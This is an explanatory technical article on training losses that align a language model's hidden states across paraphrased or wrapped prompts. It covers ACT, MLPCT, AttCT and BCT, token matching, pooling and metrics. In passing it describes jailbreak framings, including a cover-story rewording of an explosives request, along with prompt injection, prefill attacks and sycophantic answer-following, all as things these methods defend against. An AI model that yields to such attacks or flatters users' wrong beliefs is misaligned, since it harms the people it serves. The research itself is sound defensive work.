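# Hidden-layer alignment losses for paraphrase-invariant language models

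## How a loss on hidden states makes two phrasings look alike to a model

A hidden-layer alignment loss is a term added to a language model's training loss that measures the distance between the model's internal activations on two prompts with the same meaning. Training adjusts the model to shrink that distance. The goal is paraphrase invariance, which means that the model gives the same answer to a question however the user words it. "Alignment" here means lining up vectors inside a network, which is narrower than the usual sense of making an AI system act as humans intend.

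Language models lack this invariance, and ordinary accuracy scores don't show how much. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded factual and mathematical questions. They kept only rewordings that passed two automatic checks for equal meaning, and they turned off random sampling so that any change in the answer came from the wording. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original wording of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 38.4% when the researchers took its majority verdict across wordings. The two scores were close because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. On about 30% of the questions, its answers earned at least two different grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted) depending on the phrasing. In the worst combination of model and benchmark, the share was 47%.

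Larger models do better but still have the problem. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that stronger models make fewer errors on any single paraphrase but still fail noticeably often on the worst of several. Step-by-step reasoning does not reliably fix this either. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score a recorded trajectory against an instruction in words. Turning reasoning on made GPT-5.1 more consistent across paraphrases but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent.

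### From text to hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" becomes roughly seven tokens (What, is, the, capital, of, Australia, ?), and "Name Australia's capital city." becomes roughly six (Name, Australia, 's, capital, city, .). The model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for the vector at each position and adds it to that vector. The running total at a position is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is that token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. "Canberra" should get a high probability for both prompts.

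Inside a layer, attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP) then processes each position separately. Attention in these models is causal, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The token "capital" comes fourth in both example prompts, but its hidden states cannot hold the same information, because "Australia" comes before it in the command and after it in the question. A hidden state has access to the whole request only at the end of each prompt.

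In training, a loss function turns the model's behaviour on some examples into a single number. The gradient gives the direction in which to move each weight to lower that number, and the optimiser repeatedly takes small steps in that direction. Fine-tuning applies this process to a model that has already had its main training. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less memory and compute, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. Switching those matrices off gives back the original model, which is useful for an alignment loss.

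*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites a finding by Aissi and colleagues that models by default group prompts in their hidden states more by shared words than by shared meaning. If that holds generally, "What is the capital of Austria?" may be closer to "What is the capital of Australia?" than a command that rewords the Australia question is. Applying an alignment loss to the hidden states acts on these distances directly.

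### The loss in general form

One of the two phrasings, the reference prompt $r$, supplies the target. The other, the variant prompt $v$, has hidden states that training moves toward it. The loss is an average of distances:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|S|\,|P|}\sum_{\ell\in S}\;\sum_{(t,u)\in P} d\big(h_{\theta,\ell,t}(v),\;z_{\ell,u}(r)\big)
$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $S$ is the set of chosen layers, and $P$ lists matched positions, pairing token $t$ of the variant with token $u$ of the reference. The variant's hidden state is $h_{\theta,\ell,t}(v)$, the target taken from the reference prompt is $z_{\ell,u}(r)$, and $d$ is a distance measure. Training minimises $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, usually together with other losses, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the alignment term.

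Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a still more general recipe for what they call consistency training: apply two perturbations to the same input, read off some function of the model under each, and penalise the distance between the readings. The loss above is the case where the function reads hidden states. It leaves a good deal open:

- Positions: which tokens of the variant to compare with which tokens of the reference.
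- Pooling: whether to compare token by token, or first to reduce each prompt to a single vector by averaging its tokens or keeping the last.
- Layers: all of them, or some.
- Target: which phrasing serves as the reference, and whether its hidden states come from the original model or from the model in training. A stop-gradient treats the target as a constant, so that only the variant's side moves.
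- Distance: squared difference, the angle between vectors, or something else.
- Negatives: whether the loss should also push unrelated prompts apart, as the contrastive method CoIN does. Without some safeguard, a model can satisfy the loss by giving every input nearly the same representation, a failure known as collapse.
- Weight: the size of $\lambda$.

Matching hidden states can be expected to affect answers. In the extreme case, if the final hidden states at the end of both prompts were identical, the probabilities for the first token of the answer would be identical too. Later answer tokens also depend on the hidden states of the prompt, which is a reason to match more than one position.

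In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this extreme without any training. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, multiple-choice questions with extra text that recommended an answer. As the model processed each prompt, they overwrote its hidden states at every layer and prompt position with those from the same question without the extra text. The model then avoided the recommended answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the overwriting. They attributed the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the extra text influencing the model while it wrote its answer, when the overwriting had stopped.

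The loss can make a model's answers consistent without making them correct, as Africa and Mani stress. For example, a model that replies "Sydney" to both prompts about Australia's capital is consistent but wrong.

### Reworded pairs and wrapped pairs

The two Australia prompts are a reworded pair, meaning they make the same request in different words. Much of the research on alignment losses instead uses wrapped pairs, which consist of a prompt and the same prompt with irrelevant or misleading text around it. For example, "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?" is a wrapped version of the plain question.

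Wrapped pairs are much easier to match. Both prompts end in the same seven tokens, so each token of the question can be matched with its copy in the other prompt. The longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts is called the shared suffix. The model also has a simple way to lower the loss. If attention at those seven positions stops drawing on the added sentence, the hidden states there will be almost the same as they would be without it. The plain prompt is a natural reference because the model is meant to disregard the added text.

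With a reworded pair, the network has to produce similar vectors from different words in a different order, and neither phrasing is the clean one. Even the final punctuation differs between the two Australia prompts. In a chat model, the prompts do share the formatting tokens that software puts around every message to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, count about six such tokens when two requests have no closing text in common. One of their pairs consists of a blunt request for instructions on making explosives and a version in which a supposed chemistry professor asks about "common explosive materials" for a risk assessment. This is close to a true rewording, but the second version also adds a cover story designed to get the model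 to comply.

Added text must also come early enough to affect the hidden states that the loss compares. In a prefill attack, an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely". These words come after the prompt, so with causal attention they cannot change the hidden states on the prompt's tokens. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that a loss computed on those tokens therefore has nothing to correct.

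### Training on outputs instead

The main alternative constrains the model's outputs rather than its hidden states. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) introduced one such method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The model first answers a plain prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue. For example, if the model answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, "Canberra" becomes the training target for the version of the question that recommends Sydney. The model's own reply serves as the label, so no one has to supply a correct answer.

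PPCL, a method that Qiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, works on reworded prompts and does need correct answers. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, write its loss as

$$
\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE,orig}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE,par}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{JSD}}
$$

The two cross-entropy terms (CE) reward the correct answer on the original and on the paraphrase. The last term penalises a difference between the model's average output probabilities on the two, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each distribution lies from their midpoint. This divergence is symmetric and always finite.

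Output-level methods let the model reach the same answer through any internal computation. A hidden-state loss constrains that computation without specifying the answer, so training needs only prompts. The practical difference is larger for models that write long reasoning before they reply. BCT then has to train on hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens per example, whereas the loss of Shah and colleagues applies only to the handful of tokens just before the reasoning begins.

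### The main experimental setups

Most of what researchers know about matching hidden states token by token comes from activation consistency training (ACT) and its relatives. Irpan and colleagues introduced ACT in October 2025. For a clean prompt and its wrapped version, its loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,\ell}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-\mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,\ell}(p_{\text{clean}})\big)\big\|^2\Big]
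$$

The expectation is a plain average over all layers and matched token positions, $\theta_{\text{init}}$ is the weights before training, and sg is the stop-gradient. This loss is the general form with squared error as the distance, the shared suffix as the positions, and no negatives.

The experiments covered sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what the user appears to believe. The training pairs for it were multiple-choice questions with and without a user's stated preference for a wrong option. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to fulfil a request it would normally refuse. The team kept only cases where the model refused the clean request but complied when it was wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples depending on the model. They used a weight of $10^{-4}$ for ACT and 1 for BCT.

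Shah and colleagues applied ACT to five reasoning models in May 2026. They sum the loss over layers and positions, whereas the original averages it, and they compute the clean prompt's hidden states once, from the frozen base model, and store them. To protect behaviour on ordinary requests, they also apply the loss to harmless prompts paired with themselves, which keeps the fine-tuned model's hidden states on those prompts close to the base model's. Besides jailbreaks, they study prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in a document or other data that the model processes. Their training sets are small, with about 100 jailbreak pairs per model, or 500 injection examples, plus harmless prompts. They test each trained model against fixed attacks and against a small language model trained with reinforcement learning to attack that particular model.

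In June 2026 Gautam and colleagues asked whether the residual stream is the right thing to match. MLPCT, one of their two new methods, matches a wide intermediate vector inside the feed-forward block, $m=\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x$, before the block projects it back down and adds it to the residual stream. (SiLU is a smooth on–off function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.) With $m$ from the clean prompt, $\tilde m$ from the wrapped one and $n$ shared tokens, the loss is one minus the average cosine similarity:

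$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLPCT}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\ell\in S}\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\cos\big(\tilde m_t^{(\ell)},m_t^{(\ell)}\big)\Big)
$$

AttCT matches attention patterns. At each position, each of a layer's $H$ attention heads spreads a total weight of one over the positions it can draw on, which gives a probability distribution $A$. The loss averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the clean and wrapped distributions:

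$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{AttCT}}=\frac{1}{|S|\,H\,n}\sum_{\ell,h,t}\mathrm{JSD}\big(A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,\text{clean}}\,\big\|\,A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,\text{wrapped}}\big)
$$

Both methods train only LoRA matrices on the attention weights and compute their reference with those matrices switched off. MLPCT therefore changes the feed-forward states without changing the feed-forward weights, so attention has to learn to give the feed-forward layers cleaner input. For sycophancy, the team trained on 4,000 prompts and compared BCT, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT on the same five models.

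| Method | Matched quantity | Distance | Positions | Trainable weights | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Residual stream | Squared error | Shared suffix | Attention blocks | Gemma 2 (2B, 27B), Gemma 3 (4B, 27B), Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off |
| ACT on reasoning models | Residual stream | Squared error | Shared suffix, typically about 6 formatting tokens | LoRA | Qwen3 (1.7B, 8B), Gemma 4 E4B, GPT-OSS-20B, Phi-4-reasoning |
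| MLPCT | Feed-forward intermediate state | Cosine | All shared content | LoRA on attention | Gemma 3 (4B, 27B), Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 (4B, 8B) |
| AttCT | Attention weights | Jensen–Shannon divergence | All shared content | LoRA on attention | Same as MLPCT |

Except for the jailbreak rewrites of Shah and colleagues, these experiments mostly use wrapped pairs. Sadrieh and Štefánik ran the largest controlled comparison on reworded instructions. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 more from unfamiliar tasks, each with several templates for phrasing the instruction. Their comparison includes PPCL and CoIN but not ACT.

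### Scoring robustness

Sadrieh and Štefánik score a model on several phrasings, or templates, of a task and report the average, worst and best results. They use Rouge-L, which rates the overlap between the model's output and the expected answer from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on a single template per dataset, Llama 3.2 1B averages 0.479, but its worst templates average 0.210 and its best about 0.63. A user with an unlucky phrasing could therefore get much worse output than the average suggests.

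Scores by template can still miss instability. Suppose a model gets half the questions right with each of two phrasings, but opposite halves. Its average, worst and best scores are all 50%, yet it gets no question right with both phrasings. Faghih and colleagues therefore score question by question. They report the share of questions that a model gets right on every phrasing, on average, and on at least one phrasing, which in this example would be 0%, 50% and 100%. Sadrieh's experiments support this approach, since a single template was rarely the best or worst for all examples, and the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability in per-example results. Worst-case and best-case figures from studies with different numbers of phrasings are not directly comparable, because adding phrasings can only lower the share of questions answered correctly on every phrasing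 and raise the share answered correctly on at least one.

For wrapped pairs with a misleading cue, the usual measure is the biased reasoning rate (BRR) of Chua and colleagues. It takes multiple-choice questions, marks one wrong option in each, and compares how often the model picks that option with and without a cue in its favour:

$$
\text{BRR}=P(\text{marked wrong option}\mid\text{cue})-P(\text{marked wrong option}\mid\text{no cue})
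$$

The subtraction removes errors the model would have made anyway. If a model picks the marked option 10% of the time without a suggestion and 33% of the time when the user suggests it, its BRR is 23 percentage points. Chua and colleagues count changed answers and assume a baseline of zero for two of their nine cues, a follow-up "Are you sure?" and a swap in the order of the options. Irpan and colleagues report how often the model avoids the suggested answer, without subtracting a baseline, so their sycophancy numbers are not BRRs.

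Papers often report the BRR ratio, which is BRR after training divided by BRR before. GPT-3.5 Turbo's BRR for user-suggested answers fell from 23% to 3% after BCT, a ratio of 0.14. The ratio omits the starting rate, which varies between models. In tests by Gautam and colleagues on cues held out from training, Llama 3.1 8B began at 0.183 and Gemma 3 4B at 0.436, so halving the rate would remove more than twice as much bias from Gemma. BRR also doesn't count wrong answers other than the one the cue suggests, so a model that switches from the suggested wrong answer to another wrong one scores as well as a model that gets the question right. BRR has no direct counterpart for reworded pairs such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Name Australia's capital city," because neither phrasing suggests a wrong answer, such as Sydney, to count.

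## Which token positions to compare, and whether to pool them

An alignment loss needs a rule for which vector in one prompt goes with which vector in the other. The two Australia prompts show why this is hard. They differ in length and have only two words in common, and counting from the left gives these pairs:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What | is | the | capital | of | Australia | ? |
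| Command | Name | Australia | 's | capital | city | . | (none) |

The two occurrences of "capital" line up by chance. "Australia", which determines the answer, is paired with "is" in one case and a full stop in the other, and the question mark has no counterpart.

### Matching every position

In their first experiments with ACT, Irpan and colleagues paired each prompt with a wrapped version of it and trained the model to match activations at all token positions. They found that this "led to divergent behavior" but don't explain why.

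Causal attention suggests a problem with comparing positions counted from the left, though this is an inference. The hidden state of a prompt's first word depends only on that word and any fixed formatting before it. Training that moves the hidden state of "What" toward that of "Name" at position 1 therefore moves it in every prompt that opens with "What", including prompts that don't ask for a name. A wrapped pair has the same problem, because "I'm" would have to take on the hidden state of "What".

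Later positions have a subtler version of it. Suppose the training data contain both phrasings for $N$ countries, with the command as the reference prompt. When the model has read "What is the capital", its state $h$ is the same whichever country comes next. The target at "capital" in the command already reflects the country, so there are $N$ different targets $z_1,\dots,z_N$ with average $\bar z$. The squared error at that position splits into two parts:

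$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|h-z_i\|^2=\|h-\bar z\|^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|z_i-\bar z\|^2
$$

Training the variant's side cannot reduce the second part. The first part is smallest when $h$ equals the average, which blends the states for all the countries and isn't the right state for any of them. Each example keeps pulling $h$ toward its own country, so the gradients from different examples conflict throughout training. This could plausibly destabilise a model.

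Irpan and colleagues did not have this problem in their patching experiment, which overwrote hidden states without training. Overwriting changes one pass through the model and leaves the weights alone, so it can't affect other prompts. It is not quite clear which positions they overwrote. In the text, they describe overwriting all positions, after padding the shorter prompt on the left to line up the ends, but in the caption of their diagram they limit the change to the tokens that both prompts end with.

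### The shared suffix

After applying the loss to all positions failed, Irpan and colleagues applied it only to the shared suffix, and training became more stable. To find this suffix, Shah and colleagues put both prompts through the chat template, which adds the formatting tokens, and then compare the prompts backward from their ends until the tokens differ.

For the plain question and its wrapped version ("I'm fairly sure it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?"), the walk first matches the formatting tokens, then "?", "Australia", "of" and the remaining words back to "What". It then compares the full stop after "Sydney" with the marker that opens the user's turn, and stops because they differ. Many tokenisers attach a preceding space to a word, so the two copies of "What" are different tokens and the match ends one step sooner.

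With the reworded pair, the walk covers only the formatting tokens. In Shah and colleagues' example for GPT-OSS-20B, there are six: a marker that ends the user's message, a marker that starts a new one, the word "assistant", a marker that introduces a channel name, the word "analysis" (the channel for the model's reasoning), and a marker that opens the text. These tokens are unrelated to the topic, but they all come after the complete request, so the model has already read the country when it processes them.

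Shah and colleagues have some evidence that six positions are enough to change a model's behaviour. They took the average difference between the trained and the original model's hidden states at the shared suffix, scaled it to length one at each layer, and added multiples of this direction to the original Qwen3-8B's hidden states while it processed jailbreak prompts. At a multiple of ten, the original model refused almost all of them. Subtracting the same amount from the trained model made it comply with most. At multiples up to five, harmless requests were almost never refused. Much of what the model learned in training therefore appears as a measurable shift at these few tokens. The loss treats all suffix positions equally, and Shah and colleagues do not establish which of them matter.

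The rule does badly when the added text comes last. The prompt "What is the capital of Australia? I'm fairly sure it's Sydney." contains the whole plain question, but the suffix the two prompts share is again only the formatting. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the loss to the suffix makes ACT less effective against jailbreaks that insert text at the end, although the training still reduced them.

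### Matching shared text by character offsets

Gautam and colleagues locate the shared content by character position, for both MLPCT and AttCT. A tokeniser can output the character positions where each token starts and ends. In the plain question, "capital" starts after 12 characters. With the sentence about Sydney in front, it starts after 41. Every word of the question shifts by the same 29 characters, so once a program has found the question inside the longer prompt, it can pair the tokens one by one. The added text can come before the question, after it or on both sides.

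The method helps little with true rewordings. It could pair the two copies of "capital" and the two copies of "Australia", but different words come before them, so the irreducible error from all-position matching returns.

Offset matching also makes it easy to pair tokens that provide no training signal. When the sentence about Sydney comes at the end, the method pairs all seven tokens of the question, and none of these pairs helps train the model.

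### When the differing text comes after the matched tokens

Suppose two sequences start with the same $m$ tokens, and one of them continues with extra text. In a causal model, the hidden state at position $t$ of layer $\ell$ depends only on the previous layer's states up to $t$:

$$
h_{\ell,t}=F_{\theta,\ell}\big(h_{\ell-1,1},\dots,h_{\ell-1,t}\big)
$$

The initial token vectors are identical at positions $1$ to $m$. If the states at layer $\ell-1$ agree at all of those positions, the formula gives the same states at layer $\ell$. By induction they agree at every layer, whatever the weights are. A loss that compares the two sequences at these positions is always zero, and so is its gradient.

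With a frozen reference, the target comes from the original weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$, and the loss on identical text becomes $\|h_\theta-h_{\theta_{\text{init}}}\|^2$. The loss and its gradient are still zero at the start of training, but if some other loss moves the weights, this one pulls them back. Shah and colleagues use that effect on purpose when they pair harmless prompts with themselves. The loss does not teach the model to disregard the extra text.

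Gautam and colleagues ran into this case when the differing text was a prefix placed at the start of the model's reply. They measured how many percentage points the prefix added to the rate of unwanted answers, on 50 test prompts:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 36 |
| ACT | 50 | 80 |
| AttCT | 46 | 36 |
| BCT | 0 | 0 |
| MLPCT with BCT | 0 | 0 |

BCT works here because its loss applies to the prefix itself. At each prefix position, the loss compares the model's output probabilities with those the original model gives immediately after the clean prompt. MLPCT alone degraded the model, and in the combination its loss only held the prompt's feed-forward states near their original values.

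A loss with no gradient should leave the model unchanged, yet Gemma got much worse after ACT. Gautam and colleagues describe the ACT results as hovering around the baseline, but that is true only of Llama, and even Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 59.4% to 50.6%. Rounding may be the cause. Two passes over sequences of different length can give very slightly different numbers for the same tokens, and Adam-family optimisers divide each gradient by its own recent size, so they can turn tiny errors into steps of ordinary length. If so, a loss without a signal can still damage the model, and it would be worth checking before training that the initial loss is well above rounding error.

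The same paper has a second example, from long conversations in which a user rejects every answer and the model's replies grow distressed. The clean prompt is only the opening question, and matching on it would give no signal because the rejections all come later. The team therefore widened the matching window to include the model's latest reply and the user's latest rejection, a median of 612 tokens. Those turns have no counterpart in the clean prompt. The losses fell smoothly, but the behaviour got worse. On prompts from real users, the share of replies at turn 20 that a judge model rated as highly distressed rose from 62% to between 85% and 90% with ACT, AttCT and MLPCT, and fell to zero with BCT. The proposed explanation is that many different hidden states satisfy such a loss, and none of them corresponds in particular to staying calm.

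### Reading a single position

The matched position has to come after everything that differs between the prompts. The simplest such position is the last prompt token.

Gautam and colleagues tested how much of the effect of training passes through that one token. They took a variant of Gemma 3 4B trained on wrapped questions with a suggested wrong answer, and copied a single residual-stream vector from one of its middle layers into the untrained model at the last prompt token. On questions where the trained model was right and the untrained one followed the suggestion, this recovered 78% of the accuracy gain. The questions were multiple choice, so the model only had to produce one letter, almost directly from the position they had changed. The share would probably be lower for a reply of several paragraphs.

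*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (CoIN; Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares hidden states at a later position, the last token of a training sequence that contains an instruction, an input and the correct answer. The two sequences in a pair word the instruction differently but share the same input and answer. For the Australia prompts, both sequences would end in "Canberra", supplied by the dataset. The hidden state at that token has access to both the request and the answer, and much of what the two states have in common will come from the answer the model has just processed. This may be part of why CoIN aligns answers more than prompts.

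The most direct comparison of readout positions comes from mathematics. In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning, with ten attempts at each problem, and added a loss that pulls together the last-layer hidden states of correct attempts. The paired attempts are different solutions to the same prompt, with no rewording. Their hidden states had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 in the middle of the reasoning, about 0.84 at the token just before the marker that introduces the final answer, and above 0.9 within the answer.

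Adding the loss at the token just before the marker raised the 4B model's average on four competition benchmarks from 41.74 to 49.68. No other position gave an average above 43.92. The average was 42.96 with the loss at the answer itself and 40.99 with it at the last token before the end of the response, slightly below the result without the loss. The researchers attribute this pattern to how much the states at each position can still be aligned. During the reasoning, the states differ because the solutions differ. In the answer, they are already nearly identical, so the loss provides little gradient. Just before the answer, the result is already determined, but the state still reflects the reasoning that led to it.

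The benchmarks are small (the competition sets have 30 to 45 questions each) and the paper reports the best checkpoint of each run, so differences of a point or two mean little. The gap of almost seven points between using the position before the marker and using the answer is harder to dismiss. It is a reason to compare reworded prompts at a position before the answer begins, which CoIN does not do. In a model that reasons at length, the equivalent position would come after the reasoning. Finding it would require generating a full response to both phrasings at each training step, which takes much more computation than using the last prompt token.

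### Pooling a prompt into one vector

Instead of choosing one position, a loss can combine all of them. Most pooling methods are weighted sums of the hidden states:

$$
\bar h=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\alpha_t h_t,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{n}\alpha_t=1
$$

Last-token pooling sets $\alpha_n=1$ and the other weights to zero, which is the same as reading a single position. Mean pooling sets every weight to $1/n$. A position-weighted mean gives later tokens more influence, for instance with $\alpha_t$ proportional to $t$. Max pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate across tokens. Different coordinates may take their values from different tokens, so the result is not a weighted sum of the token vectors.

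Pooling disposes of the correspondence problem, since prompts of any length give vectors of the same size. The price is that different sequences can give the same vector. Take three sequences of two tokens, with states of two numbers each:

| Sequence | Mean | Weighted mean (1/3, 2/3) | Max | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (2, 0), (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (0.67, 1.33) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| B: (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
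| C: (0, 2), (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.33, 0.67) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |

All three have the same mean, so a loss on mean-pooled states would be zero for any pair of them. But their last tokens differ, so even the first word of the answer could differ. Last-token pooling would compare those tokens, but it puts no direct constraint on earlier ones.

Mean pooling also spreads the training signal evenly. For the squared distance between two means, the gradient at token $t$ of the variant prompt is

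$$
\frac{\partial}{\partial h_t(v)}\,\big\|\bar h(v)-\bar h(r)\big\|^2=\frac{2}{n_v}\big(\bar h(v)-\bar h(r)\big)
$$

where $n_v$ is the number of tokens in the variant. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$. Every token gets the same push in the same direction, including "What", which carries no information about the rest of the question.

Causal attention makes the averages depend on word order. In "What is the capital of Australia?", the country is the sixth of seven tokens, so only two hidden states can reflect it. In "Name Australia's capital city.", it is the second of six, so five can. Even if a model ended both prompts in exactly the same state, their means would differ and the loss would still penalise the model. Weighting by position only partly corrects this. Compared with a plain mean, it raises the share of weight on states that can reflect Australia from 29% to 46% in the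 question and from 83% to 95% in the command.

Identical text at the start of both prompts weakens the signal further. Suppose 100 tokens of system instructions precede two requests of ten tokens each. The instructions have the same hidden states in both prompts, because the text that differs comes later and can't affect them. The difference between the overall means is one eleventh of the difference between the requests' own means, so the squared error is 121 times smaller. Leaving the instructions out of the average avoids this.

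Outlier tokens can also distort the average. Language models often give the first token of a sequence a hidden state many times larger than the rest. Suppose two prompts both begin with a token whose state is (100, 0). One continues with six tokens at (0, 1) and the other with six at (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The means are about (14.3, 0.86) and (14.3, −0.86), and their cosine similarity is 0.99, so a cosine loss would treat the two prompts as almost perfectly aligned. This made-up example doesn't show how large the effect is in actual alignment training, but dropping the first token from the average has no downside.

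### Evidence on last-token and mean pooling

For reworded instructions, limited evidence favours comparing the last token's hidden state over pooling. Yan and colleagues tried max and average pooling in CoIN and found that the last token gave better results, but they report this in a footnote without figures. Their last token also comes after the correct answer, so the finding may not apply to a loss on prompts alone.

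Research on text embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts in tasks such as search, seems at first to contradict them. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched document collections using hidden states from three language models that had not been trained for embedding. Mean pooling beat last-token pooling for every model on all seven datasets. With Mistral 7B on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, mean pooling scored 42.10 on a 100-point measure of ranking quality and last-token pooling scored 0.35.

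They also offer a theoretical reason. It concerns how strongly the pooled vector can respond to a small change in input token $i$, written $v_i$:

$$
\Big\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i}\Big\|\le K_L A_{n,i},\qquad
\Big\|\frac{\partial \bar y}{\partial v_i}\Big\|\le \frac{K_L}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}A_{j,i}
$$

Here $y_n$ is the last token's final state, $\bar y$ is the mean of all final states, $K_L$ is a constant that depends on the model's depth, and $A_{j,i}$ summarises how much of token $i$ reaches position $j$ through all the layers. The last token depends on a single path of influence, which can fade in a long text, while the mean adds up the influence of token $i$ on every later position. These are upper limits, so they show how information could get lost but don't prove that it does. They also favour early tokens. For the final token of a prompt, the sum has only one non-zero term, so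 the limit for the mean is $n$ times smaller than the limit for the last token. Averaging helps least with a short question that has the decisive word near the end.

The same paper measures how much causal attention degrades a mean-pooled representation. One known remedy is to feed the text in twice and average only over the second copy, whose tokens can all attend to the entire first copy. This scored 68.00 on sentence-similarity tests. Blocking attention from the second copy to the first lowered the score to 54.25. An alignment loss could use the same method on reworded prompts, but the repetition quadrupled memory use in the paper's search experiments.

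Search scores are an imperfect guide for an alignment loss. The last token's state in an ordinary language model serves to predict the next word, so it represents a document poorly for search, but paraphrase invariance requires matching next-word predictions. The models in these experiments also were not trained on the pooled vector, whereas an alignment loss trains it directly.

Training appears to remove most of the last token's disadvantage. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), a survey, calls last-token pooling the most common choice for models of this type. According to *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), Qwen3 Embedding keeps causal attention and trains the last token's state with cosine similarity. Systems that average token states have often changed the attention first. LLM2Vec lets tokens attend in both directions so that mean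 pooling works well, and NV-Embed removes the causal restriction during training and learns how to combine the tokens. SGPT uses a weighted mean that favours later positions. A chat model trained with an alignment loss can't use two-way attention, because it must still write its reply one token at a time.

Last-token and mean pooling perform similarly where researchers have fine-tuned a causal model with each. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compares them on Llama 3.2 3B over four random seeds. The last token scored 0.853 and the mean 0.864 on one dataset, while on the other the last token scored 0.866 and the mean 0.851. A third variant, which placed a new trainable token in front of the text, failed with scores of 0.301 and 0.000. The paper attributes this to too little training. A simpler explanation is that under causal attention a token in front of the text can't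 attend to it, so its hidden state is the same for every input.

Most of this work changes the dataset, the layer or the training method along with the pooling. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) held those fixed and compared 19 pooling rules on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It tested how well a simple classifier could detect a property of a passage, such as an academic tone, from the pooled vector. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a passage with the property above one without it. The best rule, a two-level average, scored 0.780, and the last token scored 0.764. On properties of medium difficulty, the gap was between 0.042 and 0.113. Nearly all the passages were 300 to 500 tokens long, much longer than a typical question, and length is what hurts the last token most.

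Agarwal also added the resulting directions to the models' hidden states to see whether they changed the models' output. The directions from the pooling rules that were best for detecting a property had almost no effect on the output. An alignment loss has to change what a model writes, so a good detection score is weak evidence for using the same pooling rule in training.

A loss could also use both kinds of information, with one term on the last token and another on the mean. This would keep the two sources separate, much as *Causal2Vec* (2025) does by concatenating the end token's state with that of an extra token produced using a bidirectional encoder. The combination beat the end token alone on two models, and concatenating the two vectors worked better than averaging them.

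Translations are the extreme case of rewording, with almost no shared tokens, different lengths and often a different word order. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Liu and Niehues, 2025) aligns them with a contrastive loss on mean-pooled hidden states from a middle layer, alternating with ordinary training on the task. For one task, picking out details such as dates and places from spoken-style commands, Liu and Niehues trained the models in five languages and tested them on 15 others. The alignment loss raised the average score on those 15 from 60.2 to 61.7 for Llama 3 8B and from 53.5 to 55.3 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The five weakest languages, which were the ones in the alignment data, gained about four to five points.

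Averaged hidden states can serve as a training target where no token-by-token match exists, but it is less clear how they produce the gain. Liu and Niehues used hidden states to find each sentence's nearest neighbour in another language, and measured how often that neighbour was its translation. Averaged over languages and layers, this rate rose from 39% to 73% for Llama but stayed at 21% for Qwen, although Qwen's task scores improved more.

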